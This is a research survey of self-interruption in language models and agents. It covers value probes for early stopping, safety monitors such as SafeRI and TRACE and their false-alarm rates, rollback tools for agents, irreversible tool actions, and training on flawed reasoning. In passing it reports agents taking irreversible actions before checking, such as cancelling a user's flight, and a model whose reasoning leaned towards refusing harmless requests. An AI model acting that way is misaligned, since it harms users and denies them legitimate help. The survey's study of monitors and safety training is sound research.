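Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer. The rule is to stop as soon as $V_t$ falls below $r_\perp$. If stopping earns 0.3 and the model has a 25% chance of success, finishing earns 0.25 on average, so stopping is better. With exact values, the rule never does worse on average than finishing every attempt, because each stop replaces an expected reward below $r_\perp$ with $r_\perp$.

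In practice a probe has to estimate the value. This is a small neural network with two layers that reads the model's final hidden state at each token. To train it, Davidov and colleagues let the model complete many solutions and check the final answers. Every prefix of a correct solution gets the label 1 and every prefix of a wrong one gets 0. For a prefix whose true chance of success is $p$, the average loss of an estimate $v$ is

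$$-p\log v - (1-p)\log(1-v)$$

which is smallest when $v = p$. A single label may be misleading, since a failed solution can begin with flawless work. But if a quarter of the solutions that pass through similar states succeed, the best estimate for those states is 0.25. Nobody has to mark an onset, which spares this method the boundary problem that SafeRI has.

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. The researchers chose how many attempts to stop, then measured accuracy on the rest. They compared the rule with methods that judge the prompt alone or check once at a fixed token. On OlympiadBench, with 90% of attempts stopped, Phi-3 answered 64% of the remaining problems correctly, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen answered 91% correctly, compared with 75%.

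These accuracies apply to very few answers. Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3 would normally solve 16. With 90 attempts stopped, it gives ten answers and about six are right, so the rule has also discarded about ten correct solutions. Gentler settings also lose correct answers. On GSM8K, stopping one attempt in ten raised Qwen's accuracy from 88% to 92%. Out of 100 problems, that leaves about 83 correct answers instead of 88, so roughly half of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. Whether the higher accuracy is worth the lost answers depends on what the system does after it stops an attempt.

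A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the features of one set of problems. Even at low stopping rates, stops came on average in the first half of the solution. The probe's estimates were not well calibrated, so a reading of 0.3 did not reliably mean a 30% chance of success. The researchers therefore set the threshold from the share of attempts they wanted to stop. This requires the probe only to rank attempts correctly, but the threshold no longer equals $r_\perp$.

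### Why the first low estimate can mislead

The rule compares stopping now with finishing the attempt. It leaves out another choice, which is to continue for a while and then decide. Suppose again that $r_\perp$ is 0.3 and the current prefix is worth 0.25. The model is about to try a new approach. With probability 0.3 the approach works and the value rises to 0.7. Otherwise the value falls to about 0.06, which keeps the average at 0.25:

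$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.057 \approx 0.25$$

Stopping now earns 0.3. If the model waits for one more check, it can finish when the value is 0.7 and stop when it is 0.06:

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

Waiting is better by 0.12, before accounting for the extra computation. The prefix looks unpromising only because finishing it every time would include all the cases in which the new approach fails, and the model can still abandon the attempt in those cases.

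Davidov and colleagues include this effect in their comparison with a rule that checks only once, just before token $k$. Their guarantee is that the rule of stopping at the first low value earns at least as much as the single check, minus a term they call the expected recovery surplus:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\tau < k\}\,(V_{k-1} - r_\perp)^+\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the position at which the first rule stops. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\tau < k\}$ is 1 if it stops before the single check and 0 otherwise, and the superscript plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. The term therefore measures how far abandoned attempts would have risen back above the stopping reward. In the example it is $0.3 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.12$, the difference between 0.42 and 0.3.

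The example generalizes because in this model the stopping reward never shrinks and tokens are free, so waiting for another check cannot lower the expected reward. The case for stopping early has to rest on the computation it saves or on a belief that the attempt can't recover. If the next check in the example were 200 tokens away, waiting would be better as long as the penalty per token were less than 0.0006 in units of reward. Davidov and colleagues do prove that their rule is optimal for a model that already continues every prefix in the best possible way. The value of such a model's prefix doesn't change as it writes, so waiting could reveal nothing new.

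Real models are not like that, but in the experiments the rule still beat a single check at token 20 on GSM8K and at token 100 on OlympiadBench. Both checks come early in a solution, when the model has had little time to recover from a wrong approach, so they are a weak test of the benefit of waiting. With a later check, the model would recover more often before being checked, but it would also use more computation.

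The issue matters more for a model trained to interrupt and repair its own work, because such training is meant to make recoveries common. The value of a prefix depends on the model that continues it, so a probe fitted before the training would underestimate the value of a prefix containing an error the model can now fix. The probe might then end the attempt just before the repair. The developers would need to refit the probe after training, and perhaps require its estimate to stay low for several checks before ending the attempt.

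### Which failures the probes miss

A low chance of success isn't enough to identify what went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separated wrong solutions by whether the model could still have recovered. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. They cut each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model continue from about 60% of the cuts, usually eight times and sometimes 16. They counted a prefix as lost if at most 10% of the continuations succeeded from that point and from every later point they checked.

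By this test, 53% of the larger model's wrong solutions were unrecoverable from the start, so those problems were probably too hard for it. Another 38% were recoverable until some step and unrecoverable afterwards, and the remaining 9% were recoverable at every point, including the last. An interrupt can help most with the 38%. In these solutions, the continuations give an external measure of the onset, which is the step at which the chance of recovery disappears.

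The first probe learned from final answers, as the one in *Knowing When to Quit* did, but it was a larger network and could read all the steps so far. A failure counted as missed if the probe still gave the solution at least a 50% chance of being correct at the end of the reasoning. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the solutions that one step had spoiled and 80% of those that were lost from the start, but only 47% of those that remained recoverable. Failures with an identifiable onset were thus among the hardest for it to detect.

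The cutoff partly explains why these rates are so high. About 83% of the model's solutions were correct, so a calibrated probe with limited information will rate most solutions above 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct solutions. It would not remove the difference between the groups, which remained after the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, ranked the spoiled solutions below the recoverable ones. The hidden states therefore contain information that could support either ranking, and the probe's design determines which one it produces. The two probes differed in several ways, so the different labels may not be the only cause.

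Finding the onset, the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to locate it after reading the whole solution, and compared the probe with a rule that ignores the content and always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. On 2,289 solutions from the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the onset 46.3% of the time and the rule 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9% and the rule 50.3%. The rule does well because the onset tends to come late, typically about three quarters of the way through for the larger model.

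Even success in this test would be too coarse for a fast interrupt, since two steps are at least 800 tokens. The length rule can't replace a monitor, because the final length isn't known until the model finishes writing.

Hidden states may still contain the information despite this result. Averaging five of the probes improved on the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, but gave no clear improvement under another. Because of an extraction fault, the probes often read states from before the end of a step, and for about half the solutions the reading for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also uncertain, since 8 or 16 continuations can only roughly estimate a success rate. Two rounds of labelling disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of 815 solutions. The researchers think label noise is a more serious problem than the extraction fault. Both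 problems would also affect the use of probes to test whether training makes a model recognise its errors earlier.

Any monitor that works during generation faces a more basic difficulty, which is that the same prefix may end in success or failure depending on what the model writes next. A probe can estimate the chance of recovery, but it can't always predict the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues prove this for cases where the later values vary, though they did not measure how common those cases are.

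These findings are compatible with the gains from early stopping. The stopping rule only has to rank attempts by their chance of success, and a probe can do that without identifying which step was at fault. But the findings raise doubt about where the ranking comes from. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and how many sentences it wrote, predicted correctness nearly as well as the first probe. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, and a longer solution gives more chances for a low estimate to trigger the stopping rule. Davidov and colleagues include no length-based baseline in their main comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from length.

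### False alarms over many checks

A monitor head checks every token, so a small error rate at each check can become a large one over a whole response. If each check has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a monitor head has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false interrupt in a good answer with 1,000 checks is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The model would therefore interrupt most of its good answers of that length.

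| False alarms per check | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The last column matters for reasoning models, which can write more than 10,000 tokens on one problem. At that length, limiting false alarms to 1% of clean runs would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per check.

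Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring hidden states resemble each other. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one is usually lower than the formula gives. If each alarm lasted about ten tokens, 1,000 checks would behave roughly like 100 independent ones. Checking only every 50 tokens reduces 1,000 checks to 20 and the 63% to about 2%, but it can delay a correction by up to 49 tokens.

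Measuring false alarms over whole responses is safer. Davidov and colleagues come close to this by setting their threshold from the lowest estimate in each complete attempt, so their chosen stopping rate already accounts for false alarms accumulating over an attempt. That rate would still drift if the attempts in use were much longer than those used to set the threshold. SafeRI's published figure is harder to interpret. Between 3.9% and 8.0% of first activations were false, but this is a share of activations on benchmarks made up largely of risky requests, so it does not give the chance that an ordinary conversation will trigger the adapter.

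Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, build the accumulation into the detector. TRACE first learns 800 recurring patterns of hidden states from responses labelled harmful or safe. While the model writes, TRACE matches each hidden state to the nearest pattern, and a small recurrent network, which carries a summary from token to token, produces a risk $q_t$ for the current token. The total risk so far is

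$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1 - q_i)$$

which has the same form as the false-alarm formula and can only rise. The training uses one label for the whole response and no onset labels, so the moment when $R_t$ crosses the threshold of 0.5 doesn't mark where the harm begins.

A constant risk of 0.1% per token would push the accumulated risk over 0.5 after 693 tokens. To stay under 0.5, a safe response of 2,048 tokens, the longest in the tests, must average less than about 0.034% per token. Training encourages this by penalising a high final total on safe responses. On Qwen3-8B's responses to WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, TRACE flagged 4.5% of the safe responses, while Kelp, an earlier detector that flags a response if any single token scores too high, flagged 7.5%. But on the other dataset, S-Eval, most of the false alarms from both detectors were in the longest fifth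 of safe responses. Long responses may contain more borderline material, so accumulation may not be the only cause.

TRACE can also alter the text, without waiting for the total risk to reach the threshold. Whenever the current hidden state matches a pattern associated with harm, TRACE shifts it towards the nearest harmless pattern before the model computes the next token. In the same Qwen test, this reduced harmful answers from 87.3% to 30.6% on prompts that had originally produced harm. TRACE also made at least one edit in 75% of the safe responses, but refusals on those prompts rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. Pushing every hidden state towards refusal instead eliminated the harmful answers but made the model refuse 96.5% of the safe prompts.

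The number of false alarms a system can tolerate therefore depends on what each one does. A slight edit to one hidden state may pass unnoticed. However, a count of refusals would not reveal a loss of quality, and Garg and colleagues found that three of their six combinations of model and dataset missed one of the study's limits on text quality or the extent of editing. A false alarm in SafeRI puts the adapter in control for at least eight tokens, long enough to begin a refusal that the original model will then continue. Under the stopping rule, a single false alarm ends an attempt that might have succeeded.

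## Interrupts made as tool calls by agents

An agent acts through tool calls, so its mistakes can change things outside its own text. If an agent overwrites a spreadsheet with test data and then writes "No, that was the wrong file," the correction may keep it from repeating the mistake, but the original figures are still gone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose users can notice and discard a false statement, with agents, whose actions have effects that outlast the conversation.

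An agent can interrupt itself with a tool call that starts a rollback, which many papers call a rewind. A full rollback restores the environment, such as the files, the web page or the game board, to an earlier state. It also restores the context by removing whatever the agent wrote and observed after that point from the model's input, and it carries forward a lesson, usually a short note on what went wrong. If an agent deletes figures from a spreadsheet and the software restores only the spreadsheet, the agent still reads in its context that the figures are gone. If the software restores both the spreadsheet and the context but adds no note, the agent has no record of the mistake and may well repeat it.

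### Choosing a checkpoint

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added rollback to existing agents without training them. The software saves a checkpoint every time the agent calls the language model, containing the messages so far and a snapshot of the workspace, the folder of files the agent works on.

The agent gets two new tools. The first lists up to 80 checkpoints, with a summary of what the model wrote after each one, which tools it used and which files changed. To call it, the agent must explain why it may need to abandon the current path. The second tool carries out the rollback and requires the checkpoint's identifier and a note to carry back. The software restores the files and messages and adds the notes from all rollbacks so far. It takes earlier tool results from a log instead of running the commands again, so it does not repeat network requests sent before the checkpoint.

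The main test, MettleBench, has 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 ordered requirements each. When the agent submits its work, an evaluator describes the first requirement that the work fails, and the agent can try again. A run ends when the agent solves the task or fails the same requirement five times in a row. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
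|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue or roll back (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, the advantage over starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

One task shows where the gain can come from. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately damaged, without changing any. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. When it continued from there, it made new damaged files that did not match the originals and met nine of the ten requirements. When it started again instead, it got the originals back but lost the repairs, and after 26 restarts it met eight. With AgentRewind, it returned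 to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, used the right setting and met all ten.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the rollback at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full rollback | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| No lesson carried forward | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than having no rollback. Restoring the context but not the files scored lowest, probably because the agent then works from an outdated description of its files.

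These results are weaker evidence about whether an agent can notice a failure unaided. The agent learned what was wrong from the evaluator, and the message after each failed submission included an instruction to choose between repairing its work and going back. Zhuang and colleagues name this reliance on outside checks as a limitation. They also set no limit on steps or tokens, so the strategies may have used different amounts of computation.

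### Asking for a rollback

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent only has to give a reason when it calls the rollback tool. A reviewer, a separate call to the same model, reads the trajectory and can refuse the request. If the reviewer agrees, a further call narrows the search to one part of the trajectory, and another chooses the latest checkpoint at which the problem is absent. The reviewer also inspects the trajectory every four to eight steps, so a rollback can happen without a request.

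The software keeps the lesson in a memory outside the checkpoints. The memory holds the goal of the task, facts about the environment, the results of earlier attempts and the reason the latest attempt failed. It leaves out where the agent is and what it is carrying, because a rollback changes both.

In one household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It searched three cabinets, found a spray bottle in the third and put that on the toilet instead. It then requested a rollback, giving the mix-up as its reason. The software returned the agent to the point before it opened the third cabinet, but the memory still listed the contents of all three. The agent opened the third cabinet again, left the spray bottle there and went to the countertop, where it found the soap bottle.

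The tests covered ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments, also in text) and GAIA (questions that require searching the web and working with files). Average success was 47.0% with Qwen3-14B, 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. Each average was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best of five other methods. On ScienceWorld, the agents rolled back about once per task, but the reviews, checkpoint choices and memory updates took 10 to 13 extra model calls.

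Further tests with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld measured the effect of each part of the system. An ordinary agent solved 67.9% of the tasks, and the full system solved 76.8%. Rollback without the lesson gave 69.4%, and the lesson without rollback gave 70.5%. When only the agent's own requests could start a review, the system solved 73.4%, which kept more than half of the full gain. The agent could therefore often detect when it was going wrong, although a reviewer still checked each request.

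A wrong lesson can undo the benefit of a rollback. In another household task, the agent had to clean a cloth but picked up a hand towel first. It could hold only one object, so every attempt to take the cloth produced the message "Nothing happens." The lesson stored in memory was that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, but it took the towel again and eventually ran out of steps.

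### Training an agent to roll back

Neither system changes the model's weights. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B to use rollback, a method called ReTRAIL.

Suppose the agent has passed through states $s_0$ to $s_5$ and judges that it is not making progress. It asks to return to $s_2$ instead of taking another action. The steps from $s_2$ to $s_5$ become the abandoned branch. In a second call, the model reads this branch and writes a short reflection on what failed and what to try next. The software then restores the environment to $s_2$, removes the abandoned branch from the context and adds the reflection. The agent continues along a new branch.

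The same weights produce the actions and the reflections, but each gets its own reward. For actions, Ye and colleagues extend GRPO, which compares whole attempts at the same prompt. A rollback makes a narrower comparison possible, because the agent has now continued from $s_2$ twice. The advantage of an action is

$$A = \text{Norm}(S) + 0.5\,\text{Norm}(G)$$

where Norm is GRPO's scaling by the group's mean and standard deviation. $S$ is the progress the agent had made when it next rolled back or finished. Its group contains every such stretch of actions from eight trials of the same task. $G$ is the reward the agent collected between this action and the end of the stretch. Its group contains only continuations from the same state with the same earlier history.

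If the first continuation from $s_2$ collected no reward and the second collected 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The second term is then −0.5 for the first action of the old branch and +0.5 for the first action of the new one. Both branches share the steps before $s_2$, so the comparison excludes them. The comparison is not perfectly fair because the agent had the reflection to help it the second time, so a good result may be due to a better action or to better information.

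A rollback request is itself an action, but it gets no credit for what follows, because the reward $G$ stops at the rollback and the request adds nothing to it. If another continuation from the same state collected a positive reward, the second term counts against the request, even when the rollback led to success. The term counts in the request's favour only when the alternatives tended to lose points, as an invalid move in Minesweeper does (it loses one point). In Minesweeper and Sokoban, where the agent specifies the checkpoint in its request, choosing a good checkpoint also earns no more credit than choosing a bad one. Ye and colleagues suggest that future work could count later progress towards the request.

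### Rewarding the reflection

The reward for a reflection is the progress on the new branch minus the progress on the abandoned one:

$$r = V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{abandoned}}$$

In ALFWorld, $V$ is the largest share of the task's subgoals that the agent had completed at any point on the branch. Suppose a task has four subgoals and the agent has completed one of them at the checkpoint. On the first branch, it completes a second and gets stuck. The rollback returns it to one completed subgoal, and it then completes two more, for a total of three. The reward is $3/4 - 2/4 = 0.25$.

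Training then compares this reward with the rewards for other reflections on the same task. Reflection A is the example above, and the other two come from different trials.

| Reflection | Abandoned branch | New branch | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | −1.22 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | +1.22 |

If the reward counted only the new branch, all three reflections would earn 0.75 and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. When Ye and colleagues tried that reward, success with up to three attempts per task dropped by 15.1 points to 80.2% on Minesweeper and by 8.8 points to 84.9% on Sokoban.

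The difference measures a reflection's quality only roughly. Reflection C may be no more useful than B, since its higher reward comes entirely from a worse first branch. But the model has no direct incentive to fail first in order to improve later, because this reward trains only the reflection, not the actions before it.

The method also needs a reliable measure of progress. In Minesweeper, this is the game's points, and in Sokoban, it is the number of moves left in the shortest solution, which a search program calculates. An agent that writes software or books travel rarely has such an exact measure.

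### What the training achieved

Ye and colleagues tested ReTRAIL on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Each trial was limited to 60 model calls, including both actions and reflections, and calls made before a rollback still counted toward the limit.

They measured success in three settings. In the first, the agent could not roll back. In the second, it had one attempt and could choose to roll back up to three times, but the trial ended at the first irreversible failure, such as revealing a mine. In the third, the software also returned the agent to a checkpoint after such a failure, for up to three attempts in all.

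| Benchmark | No rollback | One attempt with rollbacks | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| Average | 71.2% | 76.8% | 89.7% |

Only the gain from the first column to the second measures the effect of interrupts that the agent chose to make. It averages 5.6 points and is largest on Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the attempt ends. The gain also increases with task length, from 1.3 points on short tasks to 7.8 on long ones.

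Extra attempts add another 12.9 points, mostly from Minesweeper, where a failed attempt shows the agent the location of one of the three mines and the reflection can pass this on. Extra attempts alone do not explain the result, since the strongest comparison method reached only 70.8% on Minesweeper with the same number of attempts. The quality of the reflection also mattered a lot. When Ye and colleagues gave the agent the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a reflection, success with three attempts fell to 69.7%, while success with one attempt fell only from 63.5% to 61.8%.

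Adding a rollback action to an untrained Qwen3-4B did not help. Its single-attempt success rate fell slightly on all four benchmarks, and the average went from 13.1% to 12.5%, well within the variation between runs. Only one of three more elaborate prompting methods raised the average by more than a fraction of a point. A model trained with ordinary GRPO, without rollback, dropped from 66.3% to 64.7% when given the action. Each rollback uses two of the 60 calls and may discard useful work, so an agent that hasn't learned when to roll back can easily do worse with the action than without it.

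This seems to conflict with AgentRewind, where GPT-5.4 gained 25.6 points with no training. But GPT-5.4 is far more capable, the evaluator's feedback identified which requirement it had failed, and it had no limit on steps. Neither study varied these conditions separately. Training may matter most for small models, or for agents that get no outside signal of failure.

### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

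In all four ReTRAIL benchmarks, the software can restore the entire environment. Even a Sokoban box stuck in a corner goes back to where it was. Outside such environments, agents often take actions that the software can't undo. AgentRewind restores files in the workspace but can't reverse a network request or a call to an outside service. Yu and colleagues give the example of an email the agent has already sent.

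*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition even if the agent can delete its own copy. A refund may compensate for a payment, but it does not remove every consequence.

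They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and put 115 in the least reversible one. Those 115 are more than half of the 203 tools outside the lowest class, which includes tools that only read information. The labels are drafts. One of the researchers, assisted by AI, rated 148 of the tools and agreed with only 75 of the labels, usually disagreeing because the tool seemed harder to reverse than its label indicated.

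A successful restoration can also do damage. In the same study, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other writer's changes. Merging the versions preserved those changes when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

When an action can't be undone, the interrupt has to come before the tool call. *Revisable by Design* (2026) shows formally that once such an action has run, no improvement to the model or its planning can undo the harm. For these actions, correction latency in tokens matters much less than whether the interrupt comes before the call. An agent can write 300 words of a mistaken email without harm if it stops before sending it, but an interrupt even one token after sending is too late.

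Agents often act first and report the problem afterwards. In one example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked agents to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agents cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available, which left the user with no flight. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which determines whether the agent should act or hold back. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in cancellation requests that fitted more than one record. In one condition, when Qwen3.5-27B went ahead and cancelled, its final message afterwards mentioned the other match 63% of the time.

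Checking every action in advance can lower an agent's success rate. When Zhuang and colleagues had a small monitor model block any tool call it judged unsafe on MettleBench, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, although GPT-5.4 mini's rose slightly. Asking a person for approval can also mean frequent interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs and found that requiring approval for all but the two most reversible classes of action would have led to about 1.6 requests per run.

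Checking only before irreversible calls would cause fewer false alarms. If each check has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, five independent checks have a 0.5% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 63% for 1,000 checks. The agent can also put off irreversible steps until it has done the reversible ones. In the flight example, it could have looked for a window seat before cancelling anything.

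## Where to place interruption points in the training data

Most ways of training a model to interrupt itself need examples of attempts that go wrong, and whoever builds them has to decide how much of the error to include before the interruption point. Placing that point at the first wrong token teaches the model to react quickly but gives it no practice with long stretches of error, while placing it near the end gives that practice but lets the error do most of its damage first.

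### Building a set of examples

The work takes six steps:

1. Run the current model on many prompts, have a checker grade the results, and keep the failures.
2. Label the onset in each failure.
3. Cut the trajectory at a chosen distance from the onset and discard the rest.
4. Write an interrupt and a repair to follow the cut.
5. Apply a loss mask to the text before the cut.
6. Add clean runs that look as much as possible like the failures.

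Labelling where the failure begins is the least reliable step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports how well models find the first wrong step in a written solution. OpenAI's o3 found it in 92% of puzzles about tracking swapped objects but in only 64% of word-sorting tasks. GPT-4, an older model without trained reasoning, scored 62% and 35%. A developer can avoid labelling by inserting a known violation into a safe answer, but the inserted violation may not resemble those the model produces itself.

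Suppose the user asks for a long account of Ilse Varden's career, based on the record in the prompt, and the model writes 400 tokens. The first 119 are correct and end with "The Salt Road appeared in". Token 120, "1921", is the onset of the error. The next sentence ends at token 150 and says that the book made Varden famous in the 1920s. The rest of the answer builds on that claim. The table shows four ways to cut the answer, and a matching clean run.

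| Cut | Input, with no loss | Target, with loss | Correction latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the onset | Prompt and tokens 1–119 | "1954", then a correct continuation | No interrupt |
| Just after the onset | Prompt and tokens 1–120 | "No, 1921 is the year of her birth. It appeared in 1954." Then a correct continuation | 1 |
| One sentence later | Prompt and tokens 1–150 | "No, the novel appeared in 1954, so it can't have made her famous in the 1920s." Then a correct continuation | 31 |
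| Near the end | Prompt and tokens 1–380 | "The date I gave for the novel is wrong. It appeared in 1954, and my account of the 1920s is wrong too." Then a short ending | 261 |
| None (clean run) | Prompt | All 400 tokens, with "1954" at token 120 and no interrupt | No interrupt |

For a cut after token $c$ in an example that is $T$ tokens long, the loss covers the positions

$$S = \{c+1, \ldots, T\}$$

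The mask also covers the correct tokens 1–119, which costs little because the clean run trains the model on the same words.

The first row has no interrupt because nothing has gone wrong yet. If its target began with "Wait, I should check the date" instead, training would set two different targets for the same text, because the clean run has exactly the same first 119 tokens. With equal numbers of both, the loss is lowest when the model interrupts half the time at this point, even in answers that were about to be correct. SafeRI places its boundary label just before the fault, but the text leading up to a harmful instruction often signals that one is coming, while the words before a false date don't signal the error.

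The clean run is most useful as a contrast to the second row. The two texts differ only at token 120, so the model can distinguish them only by comparing the date with the record. If every "1921" in the data came just before an interrupt, the model could learn to interrupt at that number. Some clean runs should therefore use "1921" correctly, as the year of Varden's birth.

Target length also affects what the model learns. If each example's loss is averaged over its own target, as in the formula for supervised fine-tuning, the interrupt's first token counts for 1/300 of the loss in an example with a 300-token target, but 1/50, six times as much, in a near-end example with a 50-token target. A set with equal numbers of each would put most of its weight on late interrupts. Ending every target soon after the repair removes most of the difference.

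### Whether training on mistakes causes mistakes

An early worry about such data was that a model trained on errors would make more of them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with school-style math problems and solutions generated by a program. Each step of a solution names a quantity, as in "Define Film Studio's Backpack as", and then computes it. A typical mistake is to name a quantity that depends on others the model has not computed yet.

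Before each correct step, the program inserted the name of a wrong quantity with probability $r$, followed by the token [BACK]. After each insertion it drew again with the same probability, so several mistakes could come in a row. The average number of mistakes before each correct step is $r/(1-r)$, which is 0.25 when $r$ is 0.2 and 1 when $r$ is 0.5. The model never trains on a calculation based on a mistake, because [BACK] comes straight after the name. This placement corresponds to the cut just after the onset.

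Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on data with and without mistakes. They kept the number of tokens the same, so the data with mistakes covered fewer problems. Accuracy on one set of hard problems still rose from 78% without mistakes to 94% with $r$ at 0.5.

The models also made few mistakes of the kind in their training data. With $r$ at 0.2, they wrote [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per solution on average, even on long problems, although the training data had one mistake for every four correct steps. With $r$ at 0.5, they wrote it between two and four times per solution on average, and a loss mask reduced that number. The mask barely changed accuracy, which averaged 97.5% without it and 97.7% with it.

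Masks were unnecessary because the inserted mistakes were random. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and $r$ is 0.5. Each correct option then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most probable option will nearly always choose a correct one. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. If half the answers about Varden gave "1921" and the rest gave "1954", training without a mask would make the false date as probable as the true one. The finding therefore probably doesn't carry over to failures collected from a real model.

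In the same experiments, detecting mistakes improved accuracy less than training on corrections did. Just after a model trained only on correct solutions had named a wrong quantity, a probe of its hidden states detected the mistake about 60% of the time. Using such a probe to make the model redo faulty steps raised accuracy on one hard set from 78% to only 80%. A perfect detector raised it to between 84% and 87%, depending on the number of retries allowed, and training on mistakes and corrections raised it to about 95%. A model that retries a step may repeat its error because it samples from the same probabilities, while training on corrections had taught the model what to write after a mistake.

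When Ye and colleagues took a model trained on correct solutions and used LoRA to fine-tune it on mistakes and corrections, its accuracy did not improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the weights worked if there was enough data. They advised including mistakes and corrections in the original training rather than adding them by fine-tuning. More recent work has successfully used reinforcement learning to teach finished models to correct themselves. Those models had probably already been trained on many corrections, so the results don't directly contradict the earlier experiment.

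They also tried making the data by inserting a randomly chosen later step as the "mistake" at each step of a correct solution. This requires no understanding of the problem, and some of the insertions aren't errors, because certain steps can come in either order. These random insertions worked nearly as well as carefully constructed mistakes.

### Starting from fixed flawed reasoning

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write the repair. The developer supplies a flawed prefix, the model generates several continuations from it, and a reward for the final result shows which ones recovered. RECAP, the method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, works this way.

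The researchers first measured how easily flawed reasoning misleads a model. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from them. The average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%.

For each harmful request, a weakly safety-trained model wrote five pieces of reasoning, and the training prefix was the first 500 words of one that a classifier labelled unsafe. For harmless requests, the prefix came from an overcautious model whose reasoning leaned towards refusing. The model being trained therefore has to switch from helping to refusing in one case and from refusing to helping in the other, so it can't get its reward by refusing whenever the reasoning looks odd. Half the safety prompts came with a prefix. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the loss mask excluded the prefix.

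An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with and without prefixes, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, in both cases. Adding prefixes raised the share of safe answers after inserted unsafe reasoning from 79.2% to 98.7%. On WildJailbreak, where the model wrote all its own reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 72.9% to 88.8%. On XSTest's harmless requests, the share of helpful answers rose from 78.0% to 91.9%.

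Further tests varied the prefixes. Here only harmful requests received them, and the first test changed the share that did.

| Share with a flawed prefix | Safe after inserted reasoning | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
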